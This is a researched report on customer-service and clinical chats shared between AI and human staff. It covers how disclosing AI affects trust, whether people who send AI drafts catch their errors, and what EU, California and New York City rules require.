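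With about 70 questionnaires in each group, differences of three to five points could easily be chance, so the students' guesses were almost useless for determining whether an AI was present. But the consent form had told every student that AI agents might take part, so the 61 percent doesn't measure how often people suspect AI without a prompt. It is better evidence about general notices such as "An AI may take part," which didn't keep students in the human-only threads from guessing wrong and gave them a reason to doubt their classmates.

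In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people trusted Airbnb hosts about equally when they believed that AI had written all of the profiles or none of them. When they believed the set was mixed, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they thought were AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) calls this the "Replicant Effect" and argues that it applies to Amazon, where readers can suspect any book. A chat shared by AI and staff is also a mixed set. If an airline says only at the start that both may reply, customers may not be able to tell which messages came from staff, and may direct some of their distrust of the AI at the staff.

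### Hidden people and hidden AI

Some companies have deliberately concealed the people behind their chatbots. In an essay for the magazine n+1, Laura Preston describes working as an operator for Brenda, a chatbot that answered questions about apartments for rent. When Brenda couldn't handle a conversation, Preston or another operator took over and imitated its style. Ideally, the renter wouldn't notice the handoff or realize that Brenda was a bot.

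Lisa's customers in the group without disclosure were in a similar position, except that they knew Lisa was a chatbot. So were some of the drivers who ordered from Presto's system without knowing that workers abroad were entering the order. A less clear case comes from the Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' own accounts of their jobs. In a 2025 account, a Kenyan man described typing intimate messages as several invented characters. He suspected that he was training AI companions or standing in for them, but he couldn't find out which.

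Concealing that a person is answering raises a privacy problem that concealing an AI doesn't. People may tell a machine something embarrassing because they think nobody is reading. Gnewuch and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people felt more comfortable asking a chatbot naive questions because it wouldn't judge them. If an employee secretly reads those questions, customers don't have the privacy they thought they had, even if every answer is correct.

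The best-known case of people learning that AI had helped write messages to them comes from Koko, an online service where people support each other's mental health. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced that Koko had used GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people, with human helpers supervising. He wrote that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than purely human ones, but once they learned that a machine had helped, "it didn't work". He added that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty." Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris replied that Koko had not paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge and that he had worded his first post badly. He didn't publish data on how ratings changed after people learned of the AI's role, so his account is only suggestive evidence.

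Laurie Clarke reported two clearer cases in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. A therapist accidentally shared his screen during an online session, and his client watched him type the client's words into ChatGPT and pick from its answers. Another client, whose dog had died, got a consoling message from her therapist that still contained the AI's note offering a more human, heartfelt version. Both clients had valued the relationship and felt hurt or betrayed. The second message corresponds to the step 6 reply in the refund chat, and the leftover note showed that the therapist had barely read it.

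Labelling such messages might not have helped. *When customers know it's AI*, a study of how companies apologise and put things right after a service failure, found that people regarded an AI's simulated empathy as inauthentic once they knew the source. Those who were more familiar with AI were more critical. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients may get used to AI replies, but this result points the other way, at least for expressions of sympathy. Customers may still accept an AI's help with practical tasks such as calculating a refund.

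### Does honesty cost more than getting caught?

Hiding the AI avoids the lower ratings that follow disclosure, but ratings may fall further if people discover it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested both effects. In 13 experiments, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, because the use of AI seemed less legitimate. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output didn't prevent the loss.

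That last result is another reason to avoid "AI-drafted, reviewed by Maria", because mentioning a review might not increase customers' trust in the reply.

Exposure by someone else did more damage than disclosure. In an article on the research, the University of Arizona concludes that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy. This doesn't follow from the experiments alone, because not every secret comes out. Let d be the trust a company loses by disclosing, e the trust it loses if a customer finds out, and p the chance that this happens. Hiding the AI then costs p × e on average, which is less than d whenever

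p < d / e

If exposure costs a company twice as much as disclosure, secrecy pays as long as fewer than half of customers find out. If exposure costs ten times as much, that limit falls to one in ten. The experiments show that exposure costs more than disclosure, but a company would also need to know how much more, and how likely customers are to find out.

The formula also treats discoveries as separate events, but they rarely are. A glimpse of a therapist's screen reveals only that therapist's use of AI, while a former employee's essay or a news report can reveal its use across a whole company. Customers who never received an AI-drafted reply may then doubt their old messages too.

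Researchers have often measured the effect of disclosing that a speaker is an AI. Disclosure led to a drop of 0.13 points among the Duke patients, close to zero for routine requests to Leon, and nearly 80 percent of purchases in the sales calls, so the loss is small in some settings and very large in others. Most of these studies compared a labelled AI with an unlabelled one and did not involve a conversation that moved between an AI and a person.

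There is less evidence on how people react when they find out later who was speaking. Schilke and Reimann measured reactions to exposure, but not in shared customer-service chats. In the online experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, most participants said they would want to know if employees were involved, and some said they would feel fooled and lose trust if they found out later. Those are predictions, and people often misjudge how they will react. Leon's unmasking came at the end of the chat itself, and many participants already suspected the truth, so it is not a clear case of later discovery. Koko's users and the two therapy clients had real reactions, but nobody compared these people with similar people who had known from the start.

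Neither d nor e includes the harm to operators who are honest about who they are. The counsellors in India were human, yet clients suspected otherwise in more than a thousand conversations. Each company that passes off an AI as a person gives users another reason to ask whether an operator is human, and honest employees then have to convince them.

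## Does a person who edits and sends AI drafts catch the errors?

A customer who believes that Maria is a person will probably also assume that she has checked what she sends. Companies that put an employee between the AI and the customer expect her to stop the AI's mistakes, and they consider the reply hers once she sends it. Whether it is legally hers is a separate question. Most of the direct evidence on whether human review stops such mistakes comes from doctors.

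### One player made of two

Enthusiasts call this arrangement centaur work, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature, because a person and a machine act as a single player. The idea comes from chess. In 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a chess program. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

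In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to how they worked with the programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves.

The best-known evidence for people and AI working together in customer support comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The company gave some of them a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies only the worker could see. The worker could send, edit or ignore each one. Because the company could train only a few people at a time, some workers got the tool months before others on the same team, and the study compared them with those still waiting.

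Workers with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained most, about 30 percent, and people with two months in the job did as well as colleagues without the tool who had more than six months. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. As in León, the machine narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers. This may be partly because the developers gave extra weight to the best workers' chats when they trained the tool.

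When the software broke down, people who had used it still performed better than they had before using it. They had apparently learned something from the suggestions, which also gives some support to the idea that the replies become the worker's own.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that giving the worker final authority "reduces the likelihood that customers receive off-topic or incorrect responses." That is plausible, but their main measures were speed, resolution and customer satisfaction, and a wrong reply can score well on all three. For example, a customer wrongly told that a fare is non-refundable may thank Maria and leave.

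### What workers do with a wrong suggestion

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at Alibaba, with more detail on what happens to individual suggestions. The study covered 5,940 fairly new support workers in early 2024. Alibaba had randomly given about half of them an AI assistant, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send a suggestion with one click or copy it into the chat box and edit it.

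Workers sent suggestions unedited in 22 percent of chats and edited them in 7 percent, averaged over workers and days. During the four weeks, they sent unedited suggestions more often, while the rate of editing stayed about the same.

The researchers also compared the AI's diagnosis with the type of problem that the worker recorded when the chat ended.

| Workers, by earlier customer ratings | Used the suggestion when the diagnosis matched | Used it when the diagnosis did not match |
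|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Highest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

Ni and colleagues call this selective use, though it is only slightly selective. If workers reliably recognised a wrong diagnosis, the figures in the right-hand column should be far lower. However, some workers may have corrected the suggestion before sending it, and a mismatch could also mean that the customer's problem changed or that the worker recorded it wrongly.

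Access to the assistant raised average ratings slightly and had no clear effect on how many customers came back with the same problem. Ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the lowest fifth of workers but fell by 0.28 for the highest fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. Ni and colleagues found that delays were a more likely cause of these worse results than undetected errors, because the best workers spent more time in their other open chats and left the customer waiting.

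### When the pair does worse than its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, is the strongest evidence against people and AI working together. Each experiment measured the performance of a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. The review reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread between scores.

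| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever partner was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was to choose among options | −0.27 |
| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

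The first two rows show how the support studies and the review can both be right. An AI usually helps the person, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would alone.

In one set of tests, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they scored 69 percent, less than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, and together they scored 90 percent, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while those who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong places.

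Maria's job involves both kinds of task. Wording a reply is creation, and deciding whether a draft is correct is a choice. Catching the most important errors depends on that choice. Going by the last row of the table, if the AI knows the fare rules better than she does, her corrections may spoil more drafts than they fix, and $240 may be the wrong amount.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and about 85 percent of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed answers, so the exact figures don't apply to chat. Julian Berger and colleagues later reanalysed the same studies and found that pairs did relatively better where people learned after each attempt whether they had been right. Support staff rarely learn that a reply was wrong unless the customer complains.

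### How a clinic drafts replies to patients

Hospitals provide the closest test, because a doctor or nurse answering patients through a secure website does roughly what Maria does in steps 5 and 6. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system worked at Stanford in the summer of 2023.

1. A patient sends a message. The software skips it if it has an attachment, isn't in English or comes from someone writing on the patient's behalf.
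2. One AI model sorts the message into general questions, test results, medications or paperwork.
3. A second model, GPT-4, receives instructions for that category, the message, a few details such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. It writes a draft.
4. The doctor or nurse sees the message and the draft, and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank reply.
5. They edit the text and send it.

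When a draft was available, the 162 Stanford clinicians started from it 20 percent of the time. The average reply took about as long during the pilot (268 seconds) as before it (260 seconds). But those who answered surveys felt less burdened, and their mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100.

*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff in Colorado used 12 percent of 21,323 AI drafts. Each draft they sent carried the label "Automatically generated and then edited by" and a name, which was false whenever someone sent a draft unchanged.

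*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, by Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), covers 23 studies. In one pilot, clinicians used 17.5 percent of drafts at first and 35.8 percent after nurses joined. Only 2.6 percent of the drafts went out with little or no editing. In another study, doctors who were given drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages.

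These clinicians edited far more than the Alibaba workers did, which may be evidence of real checking. However, a draft in these pilots usually counts as "used" if someone clicked a button, even if they then deleted every word. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure a poor indicator of whether drafts help. Of the 201 Ohio State drafts it examined, about a quarter had only strengths, about a quarter had only faults, and the rest had both. Six doctors and other primary care staff had volunteered for the pilot. Two dropped out early, and the others voted unanimously against adopting the tool because checking and editing the drafts took more mental work.

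By 2026 the number of studies had grown to 35. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Clinicians used few drafts, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time. An analysis of 146,000 conversations at a rural health system suggests that this is because editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

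Newer models should help. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared AI-drafted replies to 51 messages to cancer specialists. Clinicians rated drafts from two systems run by the hospital higher than those from Epic, the records company whose tool many hospitals use, and thought they were easier to edit. The paper still concludes that a person has to review the drafts.

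Clinicians seem to reject the worst drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they had discarded. But some omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so that difference could be chance, though it would make sense because a missing sentence is harder to notice than an odd one.

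### Four planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a researcher has to know where the errors are. Biro and colleagues arranged this in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI drafts to review and edit, four of which contained a serious error:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
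- a reply that overlooked signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors caught all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. At least 65 percent missed each error, and only five doctors noticed the problem with the child. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe.

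Those figures imply that editing is not proof of review. If at least 65 percent missed an error and at most 45 percent left the draft untouched, then at least 20 percent, or four doctors in 20, changed the draft and still sent an error that could hurt the patient.

The simulation was small, and no real patients were waiting. Because all 20 doctors worked from drafts, it can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without one. A tired doctor might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug unaided. But a catch rate of a third or less counts heavily against the claim that a reviewer makes the draft safe.

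The harm from missed errors also depends on how often drafts are dangerous. In a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues summarise, about 7 percent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If reviewers caught a third of these, between four and five dangerous drafts per hundred messages would still reach patients. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, told Mass General Brigham for *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* that a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution."

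### Why careful people miss errors

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes: commission, which means following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and omission, which means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. Sending the outdated vaccine advice was an error of commission, and missing the blood clot was an error of omission.

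Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 among the most experienced. In practice an AI would probably be wrong less often, but that might make people even less watchful.

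People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, much as airport staff search bags. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If this carries over to text, Maria will miss a larger share of the AI's errors as the AI improves, although fewer errors will probably get past her overall. The cause differs from that of the out-of-the-loop problem in driving, because she may be reading every draft but no longer expecting to find errors.

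A draft also supplies a starting point, and people tend to stay near where they start, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor writing from scratch has to consider what could be making the child ill, whereas one who starts from the stomach-bug draft already has an answer and is left to judge whether it reads well. In the cancer study, doctors who started from AI drafts wrote longer and more similar replies than doctors who wrote alone. Nobody has cleanly separated anchoring from automation bias in this work, and the two may be hard to tell apart when the suggestion is a whole message.

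Heavy workloads, complex tasks, tight deadlines and trust in the system all increase automation bias, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. Alibaba's workers were a partial exception. They used the AI's suggestions less when they had more chats open, perhaps because reading the suggestions added to their work.

Skipping the check can also be a sensible choice for the person making it. Suppose a full check costs t minutes, an error that gets through costs L minutes, and a share e of drafts contain an error. If a full check finds everything, it pays only when

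e > t / L

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this choice with an AI model as the reviewer. Each look-up took three minutes, a full check took nine look-ups, and an undetected error wasted ten hours, so fully checking every draft saved time when more than 4.5 percent of drafts were faulty (27 minutes out of 600). The reviewer caught only 32 percent of the planted defects with one look-up and 48 percent with three, but caught all of them with nine.

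If checking a draft takes Maria two minutes and an error takes up an hour of the airline's time, checking saves time overall when more than 3.3 percent of drafts contain such an error. But that hour isn't Maria's, so if the airline judges her by chats per hour, her own threshold for checking is much higher.

### What might help

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. In one experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with an AI that was wrong about one type of pattern. They misjudged that type 35 percent of the time without a warning and 32 percent with one, compared with 4 percent for people who had no AI. In a later phase, the warned group made errors 15 percent of the time and the unwarned group 24 percent, so the warning may have reduced how much people absorbed the AI's mistake.

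Seeing an AI make errors may do more than a notice to get people to check its drafts. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI for documentation, found that they checked about 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. Clinicians checked more if they had seen the AI make errors and less if they trusted it more. The survey can't show whether the trust and the experience of errors came before the checking habits or after them.

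Another remedy is to highlight the doubtful parts of a draft. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or explanations made no significant difference on average, but the choice of what to highlight seems to matter. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code. Highlighting the parts where the model's confidence was lowest didn't help, but highlighting the parts programmers were most likely to change helped them work faster and make better-targeted edits. Customer service software could simply mark every sum, date and promise, regardless of the AI's confidence. That would have drawn Maria's attention to the $420, but it couldn't mark a fare condition that the AI had left out.

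A company could require operators to make at least one edit before sending a draft, but I expect this would help little. The doctors who left the planted errors in their drafts had edited other parts, so they would have met the requirement. Busy operators would also soon learn to meet it with a trivial change, such as adding a comma.

Better evidence supports asking for the operator's own view first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide before seeing it. With 199 participants, these methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The methods are also slow, and if Maria had to write her own answer before seeing each draft, the draft would save her no time.

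She could do it for the refund amount alone. The software would hide the AI's figure, ask her to enter the amount from the booking, and stop the message if the two figures differed. In step 5 she would enter $240, the software would show that the AI had calculated $420, and she would have to find out which figure was right. This would catch her typing errors as well as the AI's errors.

Planted errors can also serve as routine training. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and show screeners whether they caught them. A chat system could put a false fare rule in an occasional draft and block the message if Maria tried to send it. This would make errors less rare and give her the feedback that Berger and colleagues found useful. It would also take up her time and could make her distrust good drafts, and if the block failed, a customer would receive false information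 that the company had written deliberately.

Some companies will prefer to have a second AI check the drafts. It doesn't get bored, but it may also be bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing content than false content, and that five kinds of fix didn't make them usable for finding omissions. By contrast, the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions and factual errors at about the same low rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, argues that nothing in a document points to what it lacks, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. For a refund, the checker would have to open the fare rules, not just read the draft.

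### What an edit proves

Researchers often use edit distance to measure how much a person changed a draft. Its most common form is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. In step 5 Maria changes $420 to $240, which takes two substitutions (4 to 2 and 2 to 4), so the edit distance is 2. In step 6 she changes nothing, so it is 0.

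| What Maria does with a draft | Edit distance | Did she check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes $420 to $240 | 2 | She checked the sum, or mistyped it |
| Reads every line against the fare rules and finds no fault | 0 | Yes |
| Sends it unread | 0 | No |
| Changes "Hello" to "Hi" and reads no further | 4 | No |

Edit distance counted in characters can score a new greeting twice as high as a $180 change to the refund. Counting whole words would score them equally, even though the refund change matters more. Because a good draft needs no changes, a company that rewards a high edit distance encourages its staff to rewrite correct replies. Edit distance is useful for comparing the quality of drafts across thousands of messages, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone reviewed a particular one.

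The four seconds in step 6 would rule out a careful reading of a long draft, but a long time on screen is much weaker evidence that someone read carefully. The Stanford researchers counted anything up to 3,000 seconds as reading time, so if a doctor left a message open during a 40-minute meeting, the whole meeting would count. Alibaba's workers typically had two or three chats open at once, so a draft can sit on the screen while its reviewer is busy with someone else.

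Even if Maria read the draft in step 6, she would have to look in the payment system to know whether a refund is on its way. A log showing that she opened the customer's refund just before sending would be better evidence that she checked than any character count. Her results on planted errors would show how often she catches mistakes in general, but not whether she checked this message.

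## What must be disclosed by law, and who answers for a shared reply?

In the European Union (EU), whether a message needs an AI notice can now depend on whether Maria checked the draft. This rule, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, has applied since 2 August 2026. California and New York City have focused instead on whether a customer can reach a person at all. None of these rules settles who has to answer for a shared reply that is wrong. For that, courts rely on negligence and employment law that judges developed long before AI could draft messages for employees to send.

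### Article 50 in a mixed conversation

Article 50(1) requires the "provider" of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction starts. An airline that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider. If the airline buys a finished chatbot and uses it unchanged, the supplier is normally the provider.

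The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, give an official reading of the article. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. National regulators will probably still follow them until a court disagrees.

Paragraph 30 deals with conversations like the refund case. An employee who uses an AI tool to help her write falls outside Article 50(1), because the customer is dealing with her and only indirectly with the tool. But a company can't avoid the duty to disclose just because an employee could have stepped in or reviewed the AI's replies. A service that mixes AI and human replies has to disclose which ones the AI generated, unless people "properly reviewed and sent" them "as the main interlocutors".

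Maria sent the messages in steps 5 and 6. She is probably the main interlocutor, since she had already written to the customer herself in step 4, but an airline shouldn't assume this, because the AI wrote more of the conversation than she did. It is harder to tell whether she properly reviewed the messages, because paragraph 30 doesn't define a proper review.

Article 50(4) requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as a news article. A publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under paragraphs 134 and 135 of the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject, deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a cursory approval isn't enough. Under paragraph 136, the exception lapses if an AI makes substantive changes after the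 person has signed off.

This standard doesn't directly apply to the refund chat, because private correspondence is not published text, but a regulator who needed a definition could still borrow it. Under it, step 6 would fail, because Maria could hardly have opened the payment system and confirmed that a refund was on its way in four seconds. Step 5 would also fail if she corrected the sum but didn't check the fare conditions. A tool that rewrites her messages in a friendlier tone after she has approved them could also undo her review, if it changed the promises in them.

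A supplier that built the drafting tool has the legal duty but can't see whether Maria read the draft. The safest design would label every draft by default and leave the airline to justify removing the label.

Article 50(1) does not protect customers who unknowingly write to a person. It would not have required anyone to mention the hidden employees who wrote as Lisa, because they were not an AI. The European Commission notes that a separate directive bans misleading statements and omissions about the main characteristics of a service. That ban might cover a hidden employee, but this is less certain.

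A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products.

### Which notices are enough

Article 50(1) makes an exception when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and it lists help-desk chatbots among the systems that still need a notice.

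Under paragraph 40, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. Paragraph 38 lists generic references to an "assistant" among the signals that are insufficient on their own, so the "Assistant" label in the refund window would fall short. A general line such as "Services on this website use AI" or a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions would also be insufficient.

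An opening line saying that both an AI and staff answer in the chat may not be enough disclosure. Paragraph 30 calls for identifying the specific AI outputs, and the opening line doesn't do that.

The guidelines treat periodic reminders as likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, health, financial and legal advice, and conversations with people in distress. A disputed refund is arguably a complaint, so the airline should plan for reminders. In voice calls, the guidelines particularly recommend reminders after an interruption or when the AI's role changes.

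Gausen and colleagues proposed "disclosure by design", in which an AI discloses that it is an AI when the user asks directly. Paragraph 40 also requires disclosure when the conversation suggests that the user is confused. If the customer replies "Thanks, Maria" after step 7, the AI should correct the mistake.

An AI agent that acts for someone else, for example by booking or negotiating, should also disclose whom it represents. In Goffman's terms, the other party should learn both who the principal is and that the author is a machine.

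### California's right to reach a person

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue when they serve customers whose account address is in California. It excludes services with a free version, lines used only between businesses, credit-reporting agencies, most hospital communications, and phone and water services that comply with the state's separate rules.

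A covered business must not present a customer service chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would probably be misled, the business must also state clearly that the chatbot is artificial. This notice must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a chatbot that speaks on the phone needs a spoken notice.

Most of the law is about reaching a person.

1. During business hours, customers must have a simple way to request a person, such as a menu option or a commonly understood phrase.
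2. The business must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to offer a specific appointment within one business day.
3. After the connection, it must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and all waiting under an hour in total.

The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A business meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, so one customer's long wait isn't automatically a violation.

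Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so a customer who waits two hours for Maria can't sue under it, though other laws may still apply. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of that revenue. The penalties would matter only if prosecutors could count each badly served customer as a separate violation, and the text doesn't specify how to count violations.

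The law doesn't address AI drafts that a person sends. It defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, but doesn't require that person to write the replies. The airline could connect the customer to Maria within 15 minutes, let her send an AI draft every four seconds, and still comply. A prosecutor might argue that putting her name on drafts she hasn't read amounts to presenting a chatbot as a human. That argument has some appeal, but the more natural reading is that the customer is dealing with Maria.

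### The dispute over AB 1609

*Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill as it stood in June, reports objections from InternetWorks, which represents online companies. The group argued that a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace need different levels of support. It said a company that offered a chatbot to a few users might have to provide staff for all of them, so it could decide to offer only a help page. It also argued that secure online tools can be safer than the phone for verifying customers' identities, and that the time limits would push staff to put speed ahead of solving the problem.

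A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill. A coalition of unions argued that chatbots get stuck in loops and fail on complicated problems, so people lose hours of work over simple matters or can't reach a pharmacist. The bill's author, Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur, made a similar case. The committee's staff added that the bill doesn't ban chatbots and applies only to very large companies.

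Both sides have a stake, since chatbots threaten union members' jobs and save companies money. The evidence in the analysis is also thin. It cites a survey in which 81 percent of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately, but the survey comes from an opinion article by a businessman whose own company ran it.

The final law addresses several of the objections. It excludes services with a free version, and it doesn't require phone support from companies that had none on 1 January 2027.

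The objection about speed still applies to step 6. If the airline meets the 15-minute limit by giving Maria more chats instead of hiring more staff, customers will reach a person sooner, but she will have less time to check each draft. The lawyer Alexei Klestoff, quoted by Davy (2026) in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, expects companies to keep automating but to need more workforce planning and save less money. That would be better for customers, but AB 1609 doesn't guarantee it.

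### Health messages in California

California has had a separate rule for health care since January 2025. Under AB 3030, a clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health has to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer must come at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout a continuing chat, and play at the start and end of an audio message.

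Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. This wording is clearer than the EU's about who must do the reviewing, so a receptionist's approval wouldn't count. But the law doesn't define how carefully the provider must read, and the doctors who missed planted errors in a simulation had presumably read the drafts.

AB 3030 covers only clinical information, so it doesn't apply to messages about appointments or bills. AB 1609 exempts hospitals for those messages. A hospital chatbot that discusses a patient's bill can therefore fall outside both laws.

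### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration proposed a rule that would require businesses in New York City to disclose automated customer service systems and let customers talk to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). The administration called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California had passed a similar law three weeks earlier.

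The proposal is broader than AB 1609. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, whatever its revenue. Automated systems would have to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid irrelevant or incorrect information, whereas AB 1609 sets no standard for the chatbot's answers. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that a business would have to connect people to an employee quickly if the chatbot couldn't meet their request. This could help customers who never think to ask for a person, while in California the 15 minutes start only when a customer asks for one.

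A proposed New York City rule would make it a deceptive trade practice not to tell consumers clearly at the start that they aren't dealing with a human, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The rule would cover phone menus as well as chatbots, with fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that.

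For shared conversations, the main difficulty is the rule's scope. Sundaram reports that it covers systems in which technology makes all or "substantially all" of the communication. If the "system" is the airline's chatbot, the rule clearly covers steps 1, 3 and 7. If the system is the whole chat, the airline could argue that the rule doesn't apply because Maria sent half of the six replies. The city could respond that the AI worded nearly all of steps 5 and 6. A final rule could settle this by stating whether an AI draft that an employee sends counts as the employee's communication.

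The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Samuel Levine, who heads its consumer protection department, said the starting date would depend on how many comments arrived and that companies would then get time to adapt.

### Can a chatbot be the only way to contact a company?

The EU's main ruling on this question came after a German consumer federation sued Amazon because its website didn't clearly show a phone or fax number before a purchase. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *An e-commerce platform such as Amazon is not obliged in all cases* (2019), EU law at the time did not require every online seller to set up a phone line, but sellers had to offer a way for consumers to reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. Instant messaging or a callback service could be enough, and national courts would judge each case.

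The court's summary doesn't mention chatbots. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a set of law blog posts, concludes that a chatbot cannot be a company's only contact channel. The ruling alone doesn't quite establish this, because a company could argue that a good chatbot provides quick and efficient contact. The conclusion is stronger now because EU lawmakers amended the directive to require traders, since May 2022, to give consumers a phone number and an email address before a purchase.

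Another EU directive goes further for financial services sold online. Since June 2026, a consumer who deals with a chatbot or similar tool before signing a contract has had the right to ask for a person. This right wouldn't help the refund customer, who is dealing with an airline.

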